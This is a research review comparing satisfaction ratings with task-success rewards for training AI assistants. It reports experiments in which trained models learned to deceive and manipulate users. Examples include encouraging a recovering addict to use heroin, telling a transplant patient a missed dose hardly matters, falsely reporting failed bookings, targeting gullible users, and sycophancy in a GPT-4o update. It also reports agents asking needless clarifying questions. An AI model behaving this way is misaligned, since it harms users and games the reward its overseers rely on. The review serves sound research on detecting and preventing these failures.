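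Bodhwani and colleagues also tested whether a judge with more information would do better. They used a larger set of about 3,700 conversations by 25 configurations of models from six companies, in which 40.2% of conversations failed. One LLM judge was given the tool calls and the customer's goal, and only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed. Another played an ordinary shopper and was given only the visible messages, and 32.7% of the conversations it rated satisfying had failed. The extra information probably explains much of the difference, but the first judge was also instructed to score task resolution and compliance with company rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information. The better-informed judge did less well on what appears to be the panel's own sample, where 47.6% of the conversations it accepted had failed, and it gave the T-shirt conversation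 7 out of 7.

The panel's result may not hold for users in general. The raters were reading someone else's conversation and had nothing at stake. They were told to rate the feeling of being served and warned that an assistant can feel great without solving the problem, which is close to being told to ignore whether the task succeeded. Bodhwani and colleagues also chose the sample's mix of tasks and outcomes, so its failure rate isn't one that a company would see in practice. If they drew evenly on the 12 configurations, more than half of the failures came from the four crippled ones. In the larger set, only 3.5% of failures were conversations that broke off early.

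The outcome check may also measure something customers don't want. Some airline tasks call for a refusal, so an assistant that gives in pleases the customer but fails the check. This could explain why conversations that satisfied the simulated shopper failed 62.1% of the time on airline tasks and only 24.1% on retail tasks, although the airline tasks may also be harder. To the extent that refusals explain the difference, the ratings accurately reflect what the customer wants, which conflicts with what the airline wants.

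### Averages and single conversations

Gan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between task progress and satisfaction, which looks like the opposite result. Participants in this part of the study had tasks such as booking a flight or scheduling a meeting, and a program tracked how many of the required steps the assistant had completed. But they calculated the correlation from seven pairs of averages, one for each model, so the margin of error runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. A correlation between averages can also be far higher than the correlation across single conversations.

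Ratings can correlate weakly with task success in individual conversations but strongly when averaged by model. For example, suppose that completing the task adds half a point to the user's rating, and that everything else moves the rating at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If half of all conversations succeed, the correlation between success and rating is only 0.16. If we instead compare several models whose success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and average 1,000 conversations for each, the random part nearly cancels out. The correlation between average rating and success rate is then about 0.9.

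Both studies contain comparisons that allow a test of this on real data.

| What the comparison relates | Between averages | Between single conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues: perceived task effectiveness and overall rating | 0.96 (7 models) | 0.78 |
| Gan and colleagues: perceived understanding and naturalness | 0.96 (7 models) | 0.52 |
| Bodhwani and colleagues: simulated shopper's satisfaction and task success | 0.77 (25 configurations) | No better than chance at ranking successes above failures |

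The last row is the most informative because the outcome is objective and the judge is the same in both columns. The 0.77 is calculated from the averages that Bodhwani and colleagues list for each configuration. For single conversations, they report that the shopper's rating was higher for a success than for a failure 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So satisfaction can be a decent guide to which model is better even when it is nearly useless for telling which of that model's conversations went well.

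The 0.87 also covers only differences between models, which the standard errors given by Gan and colleagues imply made up about 11% of the variation in task progress. The other 89% was between conversations with the same model, and averaging removes it.

Training depends on that other 89%. The method described earlier compares eight attempts by the same assistant at the same task, so it gains nothing from the tendency of better models and easier tasks to please people more. The relevant correlation is the one within those eight attempts, which neither study measured. In GAUGE's larger set, this correlation is probably even lower than the figure for single conversations, because part of any association in a pool of 25 configurations comes from differences between them.

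Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gan and colleagues' participants were the users themselves. They earned an extra dollar for completing the task and saw a panel showing which steps the assistant had finished, so they had a reason to care about the outcome and knew far more about it than GAUGE's raters. A satisfaction reward might therefore follow success fairly well where users can see the result, such as a light turning on, and poorly where they have to rely on what the assistant tells them. A direct test would show the panel to only half of the participants and compare how closely satisfaction follows success in single conversations.

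If everything else that affects a satisfaction rating were random, the rating's weak correlation with task success would only slow training down. But ratings also depend on the assistant's tone, the length of its answers and how confidently it reports success. The assistant controls all of these, so they can do the same damage as systematic errors in an outcome check.

### What a check leaves out

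Chen and colleagues collected ratings from developers doing their own work in OpenHands, randomly assigning sessions to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, two leading models of 2025. GPT-5 was ahead on six of seven related benchmarks, but users rated it about 8% lower overall and preferred Claude on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task. The benchmarks and ratings differed most on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0% on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in the ratings.

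Chen and colleagues describe the two sets of differences as weakly anti-correlated, but the seven pairs of figures they list have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. Some of the task categories contain only a few dozen ratings, so neither correlation is strong evidence. The overall preference is better evidence, and users' behaviour was consistent with it. Sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up.

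One explanation is that the benchmarks mostly give an agent a complete description and let it work alone, whereas these users explained what they wanted as they went along, with a median of ten messages per session. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found users growing frustrated over repeated failed tests and missing software components. A check of the final code gives a fix that works at once the same score as one that takes an hour of the user's help. It also doesn't measure whether the agent kept the user informed, but satisfaction rose by about 3% when OpenHands showed users the agent's plan.

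Similarly, among the voice assistants, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 55.7% of the required steps and Qwen3-Omni 36.6%, yet users were slightly less satisfied with GPT-4o-mini-audio (3.52 against 3.73). The difference in satisfaction is well within the margin of error, but a lead of 19 percentage points in progress evidently did not make users more satisfied. Among people who complained about GPT-4o-mini-audio, 30.9% mentioned that its voice or language kept changing, compared with 6.8% across all the assistants. Checking the calendar or the flight booking would not detect this problem, just as the check in PersonaCUABench did not account for users who wanted to see a draft first.

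## What assistants learn from satisfaction ratings

Users notice many problems that outcome checks don't measure, such as curt replies, lectures, and requests for details they have already given. Training on ratings can therefore make an assistant more pleasant to use, and it can also improve the assistant's work where users can see that work. Naous and colleagues' assistant met more of its users' specific requirements after training only on simulated ratings.

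Training on satisfaction ratings seems to change an assistant's tone most readily. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, who can attach a heart to a message they like. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts whether a message will get one, then trained versions of Llama 3 to score well on this prediction and on separate measures of helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because hearts predict whether new users stay. When the share of a user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

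The researchers then tested the versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A version that gave the heart prediction a small weight received 9.7% more hearts than one that ignored it, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where warmth is much of what users want.

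Assistants should also learn patience from ratings. Some of Shoaeinaeini and colleagues' models were hostile towards disagreeable users and lost most comparisons because of it, so a satisfaction reward would discourage such hostility. The evidence that assistants learn brevity is weaker. Some users of Gan and colleagues' voice assistants complained of long-winded answers, so shorter ones would probably have raised some ratings. But Han and colleagues deliberately built a reward model whose scores depended little on length, and their assistant's replies stayed within 2% of the original length.

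Ratings can also help an assistant adapt to individual users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time. An assistant that remembers past conversations could learn which users want only the answer and which also want the reasoning, but it could also learn which users prefer encouragement to the truth.

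### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment. A language model playing the user scored each of the assistant's messages, and the sum of those scores was the reward for the conversation. They used the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad examples for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. This training method needs only a good or bad label for each example, which is what thumbs up and thumbs down provide. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

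In the therapy setting, one of four, simulated users describe a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs and rate the assistant highly if it supports them. In one conversation, a chef who has given up heroin after an overdose is nervous about a critic's visit and asks about taking a small hit to get through the evening. The trained model tells him it's a great idea.

In the politics setting, users ask for the assistant's opinion in words that reveal their own. The model learned to agree emphatically, however extreme the user's view. When one user suggested that violence is sometimes necessary, the model praised Stalin for getting the job done.

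In the advice setting, undecided users ask whether to try something harmful, act on the conversation, and then return to rate what the assistant says next. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who take the harmful action have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The assistant can therefore get higher ratings by persuading users to act, and it learned to leave out the risks. One user, a transplant patient, asks whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The assistant replies that it is sure missing one dose won't make a huge difference. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the assistant congratulates them.

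The booking setting does not depend on any such weakness in the user. Someone asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tend to give a poor rating when the assistant mentions the error. After training, the model often reported a successful booking, even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, or asked for more details as if no error had occurred.

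The model learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement, even though the original model rarely did so outside the advice setting and its safety training discouraged it. New behaviour came only from random variation between the model's replies, but training picked out harmful ones within a few rounds and made them steadily more extreme.

### Targeting the few who reward it

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward an assistant for recommending heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into a majority who preferred sound advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement. The assistant could read a short profile of each user that included some character traits. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sound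 advice.

One example uses two versions of a user called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and snaps at his wife. Both send the same message asking for help. If his profile describes him as independent, the model praises him for acknowledging the harm and offers to look for its causes. If the profile describes him as gullible, the model tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

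Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 point for the 2% and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Encouraging all users would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would eliminate that behavior. Encouraging only the 2% would change it by +0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart therefore always gets a higher average rating by treating them differently, however small the minority is. A smaller minority only gives the model fewer examples to learn from. A developer who watches the average rating would see it rise by 0.02 points.

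The profiles made the two groups fairly easy to distinguish. In further experiments, where half of the users rewarded encouragement, the model could also learn to target those users from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in their first messages, or their second message alone, though it made more mistakes in some of these cases. This risk is lower with paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its reply. It can then learn to exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

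### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

They then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a low threshold. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none was best in every setting.

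In the booking setting, adding the veto stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to discourage the user instead. In one example, a user wants a weekend pass for a film festival but worries that reading subtitles will be tiring. The original model mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. The model trained on ratings alone invents a pass and a price. The model trained with the veto agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a trailer before committing to a whole weekend. This last reply contains nothing false, but the user may never learn that the tool failed.

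The filters failed for different reasons. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline conversations that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often didn't recognize the problem.

Standard tests were little help in finding the damage. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored no differently from the original, since a benchmark's general questions don't come from those users. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had trained models reason privately before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like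 deliberate manipulation, but it mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, so someone checking it for bad intent could easily find it sincere.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the assistant usually sent only one or two messages before the conversation ended. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm didn't noticeably increase. The results therefore show what a fairly simple training method does when some users reward bad advice, but they provide little evidence of how many real users would reward it.

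### What an outcome check would have caught

Checking the booking records would have removed the incentive to lie, since the false report and the honest one would both score 0 and training would favor neither. Talking the user out of the trip would also score 0 if the check used the original request. Such a check protects whatever honesty the model starts with but doesn't add to it. It has to use the records, since GAUGE's annotators saw only the messages and could not tell failed conversations from successful ones.

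The other three settings have nothing like a booking record. The chef has promised his wife to stay clean and also wants permission to break the promise. Someone could check months later whether he was still off heroin, but they would need access to his life outside the chat and would have to decide that sobriety was the goal. Checking whether he got what he asked for that evening would reward the same encouragement his rating did.

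The transplant patient hasn't decided what to do, so there is no request to compare the result with. If any decision the patient makes counts as a success, so does skipping the dose. Comparing the reply with a doctor's reference answer could reveal the error in claiming that one missed dose hardly matters, but a reply that contains no false sentence and leaves out the risk of losing the organ would be much harder to catch.

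An outcome check could also catch factual errors in politics, such as a wrong date or an invented statistic. But it has no reference answer for whether violence is ever justified, and the model's main fault was repeating each user's opinion back to them. An outcome check would therefore have fixed the problem in one of the four settings and caught only some false statements in the others.

### Ratings from real users

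Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta shows some of the same effects with real users. As the weight on hearts increased, the assistant's helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences, fell by 4% and then by 16%. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. In some conversations, the version with the larger weight said goodbye in every message, and one reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice to chat.

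The goodbyes arose because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as others to get one, so the farewell was rewarded for satisfaction that came from earlier messages. In one comparison, a user says that their day is going badly. The original assistant asks what is on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply doesn't ask, says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources.

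Hearts did increase, so the reward model had predicted users' reactions fairly well. Before this training, its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot had also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version produced. But it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals and was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so its scores could accurately predict which version users would like without identifying the most truthful one.

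The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

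The update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. The episode is consistent with Williams and colleagues' results, but it can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings, because the update made several changes at once and OpenAI doesn't say how much weight the ratings had.

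It does show how ratings can mislead the people who decide on a release. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and usage with those for the old version. The users liked the update, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the user signals were positive. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a test of whether users are pleased. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the user data look good.

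### Approval of conversations that may do harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared users' ratings with the possible harm in their conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and Anthropic estimates them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind.

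Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in these conversations with the share in all rated conversations.

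| What the conversation may distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The middle column doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, and some of these conversations may have been good. In one test case, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day asks the assistant to decide what they should do next. The study's scheme counts telling them to stop work and eat as disempowering, but many people would call it helpful. Still, the pattern was similar across topics, so more generous ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it.

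The low ratings in the last column are partly a matter of definition, because Sharma and colleagues looked for expressions of regret as one of the signs. The exception was users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's support, and had sometimes ended relationships or confronted people because of it. They mostly kept believing the theory and giving good ratings.

Raw ratings are rarely the only reward, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. The model evidently did not share the bias in the thumbs ratings, but using it as a reward would not have reduced disempowering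 replies.

### Rating the result instead of the promise

Users often rate a conversation before they know how things turned out, so one remedy is to ask for the rating later. A user who has arrived at the restaurant and found no reservation will no longer rate the false booking highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on such hindsight ratings, along with a theory of why the timing matters.

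After the conversation, the user does something, such as buying a television, and the consequences have some value for them, called utility. The two kinds of rating estimate this utility from different predictions:

foresight value = average utility over the outcomes that the user expects

hindsight value = average utility over the outcomes that a world model predicts

Here the world model is a language model that simulates what happens after the user's decision. The assistant can raise the foresight value by helping the user choose well or by making a bad choice sound good. As long as the world model doesn't read the assistant's claims, exaggeration doesn't raise the hindsight value, so the assistant has to lead the user to a better decision. The world model will make mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can't gain by causing more of them.

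Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated online shop. A customer must choose between three products, or buy nothing, and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the price and eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask about the features. The utility of the customer's decision is

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product that lacks the required feature
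- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they buy a suitable one

If the two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one has a utility of 1 and the more expensive one 0.77. Another language model played the customer, talked to the assistants of two shops and judged which gave better service. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. The customer made the comparison right after the conversations for ordinary training, but for hindsight training it was first told whether the chosen product met the requirement.

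With ordinary training, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. The final assistant, a version of Llama 2, had an average rating of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative utility, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had the feature when they didn't, or when the shop's data didn't specify it. With hindsight training, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility was 0.18.

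A weaker world model worked nearly as well. The average utility was +0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself. Hindsight training on shopping conversations alone also improved honesty outside shopping. After this training, a version of Llama 3 scored 0.50 on a benchmark for avoiding made-up information, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after ordinary training.

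Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of two versions of Llama 3 and rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. The participants gave a second rating, and the buyers could return the product. Liang and colleagues count a return as regret.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Hindsight rating | Utility | Regret |
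|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are practically the same, so a company that asked only at the end of the chat would not have known that customers of one assistant mostly regretted their purchase while customers of the other mostly didn't. Training also changed how the first rating related to the quality of the purchase. For the assistant trained on hindsight, people who gave higher first ratings tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other assistant. An immediate rating can thus be a reasonable guide to an honest assistant's work but become unreliable once an assistant has been trained on it.

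### What a later rating still misses

Hindsight training removes the reward for false claims that the user will eventually discover, but it does less about things the user never finds out. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models have them, one for $950 and one for $770. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings claims that only the $950 model is suitable. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain, although the utility of the purchase is only 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the customer learns everything about all the products, but real customers rarely learn that much.

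People who decide against something learn even less. The participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, and the film fan who stayed away from the festival likewise had no missing ticket to notice. A hindsight rating would therefore probably have stopped the false booking reports in Williams and colleagues' experiment, but not the attempts to talk users out of booking.

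Even a delayed rating can come too early. In the advice setting, the patient rated the assistant again after skipping the medicine, but organ rejection could take weeks to appear, and training on that rating taught the assistant to leave out the risks. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error shrinks with each additional period the rating covers. If each month counts 10% less than the one before, a rating that covers one month leaves out 90% of the total weight, and one that covers a year still leaves out 28% (0.9^12). Few users will answer a question about a conversation they had a year ago, so developers would mostly have to rely on simulated outcomes. The simulation can use product data for a dishwasher, but for a missed dose or a broken relationship the simulated outcome is a guess, and the accuracy of the reward depends on that guess.

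Waiting also doesn't help when the conversation has changed how the user interprets later events. The users who adopted conspiracy theories had already acted on them, often to their detriment, and still approved of the conversation. Someone who believes their colleagues are spying on them can take a cold reception at work as further proof that the assistant was right.

Finally, the definitions of foresight and hindsight value both assume that the user's preferences stay the same. Liang and colleagues ensured this in the shopping study by telling each participant which feature to look for. A real customer might come in wanting 8K resolution and leave convinced that a large screen matters more, perhaps because the large screen was the one in stock. If they were happy with it a year later, they would sincerely give a high hindsight rating, which would reward the assistant equally whether it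 had given good advice or talked them into buying what was easiest to sell.

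## What assistants learn from task success, alone and combined with ratings

An assistant trained on a final success score learns to ask questions, check its work and try again only because conversations in which it does these things succeed more often. For example, the question about the Friday flight raised the success rate from 50% to 100%.

Training on task success also favours checking and retrying. Suppose the airline's booking tool fails without warning one time in five. An assistant that books and stops succeeds 80% of the time. One that looks up the reservation afterwards, and books again if it is missing, succeeds 96% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8), and a third attempt would raise this to 99.2%. But the score is 1 whether the booking goes through on the first attempt or the third, so the assistant has no incentive to get it right the first time unless the reward also penalises extra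 steps.

### Better at recovering than at avoiding mistakes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found this pattern by comparing small models before and after training that rewarded final success. (They are not the Zhu and Jin who audited ten benchmarks.) The tasks included coding problems, database queries and FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid safely.

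With ten turns per coding problem, a trained model solved 59.0% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts, up from 48.3% before training. But with a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, down from 34.0% before training.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the model in identical situations and compared the quality of their next actions. For code, they measured quality by the share of tests passed. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations on the coding problems and 42.8% on FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained version solved 38.5% of the coding problems, compared with 22.9% for the original.

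During training on the coding problems, the model's final reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of its individual steps fell by 0.097, so it had become better at recovering from errors but not at avoiding them. This matters little when the assistant can undo a failed attempt, as with most code, but it is worrying when a step is irreversible, such as cancelling a ticket that the airline won't reissue.

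One remedy is to vary the number of turns allowed during training and tell the model how many remain. A tight limit leaves the model fewer turns to recover from an early mistake. With this change, the same model solved 38.1% of the coding problems with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them. Most of the turns in these experiments were exchanges with software. A user might grow impatient with repeated attempts, and a score based only on task success doesn't record that.

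### How CollabLLM rewards a good question

Wu and colleagues deal with the user's time by including it in the reward. COLLABLLM, which values a message by the average score of the conversations that could follow it, gives a finished conversation the score

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating

The task score comes from the outcome check. Length is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the conversation, and λ sets the penalty per token, up to a total penalty of 1. The judge is a language model that rates, from 0 to 1, how engaging the conversation was.

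Wu and colleagues sample the possible continuations by having GPT-4o-mini play the user for a fixed number of turns, a method they call forward sampling. They tried one, two and three turns. Looking further ahead generally helped, but they chose two turns as a compromise with cost. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to prefer the replies with the higher averages.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply is a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user requested. Another reply asks which word-splitting tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the function, but both replies get an immediate task score of 0, because the function is wrong and the second reply contains no program. When the simulation looks two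 or three turns ahead, the second reply scores much higher because the user's answers lead to a program that passes every test.

The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the trained model, in that order. The simulated user had a hidden goal in each task.

| Task | Quality of the result | Engagement, rated by a judge | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
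| Writing a document (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 / 35.0 / 36.8 | 46 / 62 / 92 | 2.49 / 2.18 / 2.00 |
| Writing code (% of tests passed) | 9.3 / 11.0 / 13.0 | 22 / 34 / 52 | 1.59 / 1.51 / 1.31 |
| Solving maths problems (% correct) | 11.0 / 12.5 / 16.5 | 44 / 46 / 60 | 3.40 / 2.90 / 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues report that the quality of results rose by an average of 18.5% over the better of the two untrained models, or 2 to 4 points. Engagement rose far more, as one might expect, since the reward includes a judge's rating of engagement. The task score probably had little influence on training with the maths problems, because even the trained model got only one in six right. The task score was therefore 0 in most conversations, and only length and engagement could distinguish a good reply from a bad one.

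The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, up from 10%.

People still liked the trained assistant. In the study, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time taken by 10.4%. It was also 15.6% faster than the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant said had asked "the same questions over and over". A user of the original model complained that it had agreed with nearly everything.

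No assistant in the study was trained on the task score alone, so the study can't show how effective a task-success reward would have been by itself.

### Training on success alone

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did separate these components. The researchers had a language model rewrite bug reports from SWE-bench Verified as vague requests, cutting the average length from 194 words to 11. The agent had to name the functions that needed changing. It could question a simulated user who had the full report and a preference about questions, such as multiple choice only, one at a time, or none.

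Their method, PPP (for productive, proactive and personalized), adds up three rewards: one for the task, one for sparing the user effort and one for following the user's preference. The effort reward is

- +0.05 if the user can answer every question from the full report
- −0.1 for each question that the user can't answer
- −0.5 for each question that would send the user off to read code or documentation

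The preference reward is also +0.05 for full compliance, with a penalty for each violation. Asking any question subtracts a full point if the user wanted none.

Sun and colleagues then trained the same model without some of these rewards. In the table, the effort score is the percentage of conversations that spared the user effort. Among conversations with at least one question, the preference score is the percentage that followed the user's preference. Changes from the original model are in brackets.

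| Rewards used in training | Finding the right functions | Sparing effort | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Success only | 56.77 (+18.18) | 42.45 (−1.25) | 57.43 (−11.64) |
| Success and preferences | 53.35 (+14.76) | 37.75 (−5.95) | 94.21 (+25.14) |
| Success and effort | 55.48 (+16.89) | 87.15 (+43.45) | 47.25 (−21.82) |
| All three | 56.26 (+17.67) | 75.55 (+31.85) | 89.26 (+20.19) |

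Training on success alone made the agent much better at the task but worse at following preferences. Training on all three rewards led to nearly the same task success, with large gains on the two measures of consideration for the user.

The agent's questions probably became more burdensome, even though its effort score fell by only 1.25 points. The score also counts a conversation as a failure when the agent gives a wrong answer without having asked anything. An agent that finds the right functions far more often should make this mistake less often, so its score should have risen if its questions had been no more burdensome than before.

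Sun and colleagues also found that without the effort reward, as training went on, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. In preliminary trials without bonuses or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per conversation, and 51% of them were good. With the penalties it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With the bonus as well, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. An agent trained on a success reward can learn to ask questions, but it doesn't learn to limit them if they carry no penalty.

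The second task was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching through documents. Training on success alone again improved the results (+7.25) and reduced compliance with preferences (−16.55), but this time the effort score rose by 2.00. The harm to preferences is therefore more consistent than the change in effort. It is also easier to explain, since the check gives a correct answer the same score whether or not the agent asked its questions in the form the user wanted.

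The agent trained on all three rewards learned to ask about every vague bug report, up from half of them, while rarely asking about precise ones. On the harder task of repairing the bug, which it hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague requests but fell slightly with precise ones, from 55.8% to about 53%.

### Efficient but cold

Training on task success made the assistant ask too many questions in PPP, but made it go silent in *CollabBench* (2026). *CollabBench* uses two cooperative games, one in which two players search a house for a list of objects and one in which they cook together. A language model plays the human partner, with a personality that may be anxious, indecisive or unwilling to talk.

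The full training reward combines an efficiency reward for the whole game with an affective reward for each step. In the affective reward, the assistant gets points for sending a message, and a judge adds points if the assistant is helpful, trustworthy and empathetic towards this particular partner.

Without the affective reward, the assistant still became much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. In these games, sending a message takes up a turn that the assistant could have used to fetch something. In PPP, the assistant lost nothing by asking a question and often got a missing fact. Both assistants learned to communicate as much as it helped their score, so the PPP assistant asked more questions than the user wanted, while the game assistant sent too few messages.

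Fifteen people then played the house game with the original model, the model trained on efficiency alone and the fully trained model. Both trained models finished in significantly fewer steps than the original. Participants described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold, and rated the fully trained one much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy. An assistant rewarded for sending messages will naturally send more of them, but the participants' ratings were not part of the reward, so they are independent evidence that people valued those messages. The study is small, however.

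### Replacing success with estimated satisfaction

Before large language models, researchers compared these rewards directly using telephone systems that helped callers find a bus or a restaurant. These systems chose each action from a short list that included requesting a detail, confirming one and giving a result.

Asking every caller for a rating was impractical, so the researchers estimated satisfaction. Experts had rated each turn of 200 recorded calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line on a scale of 1 to 5, a score known as interaction quality. A small statistical model learned to predict this score from 16 features, including how often speech recognition failed and whether the system repeated itself. The features included no information about what the caller wanted.

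*On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) trained two versions of a bus information system with simulated callers. One version got 20 points for a successful call, and the other got 20 points if the estimated quality of the call was at least 4. Both lost a point for every turn. The version trained on quality succeeded in 56.3% of calls, and the version trained on success in 45.4%. With only five training runs each, the difference was within the margin of error.

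Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, extended the comparison to restaurants, hotels, laptops and televisions. They used these two rewards:

success reward = 20 × S − number of turns

quality reward = 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns

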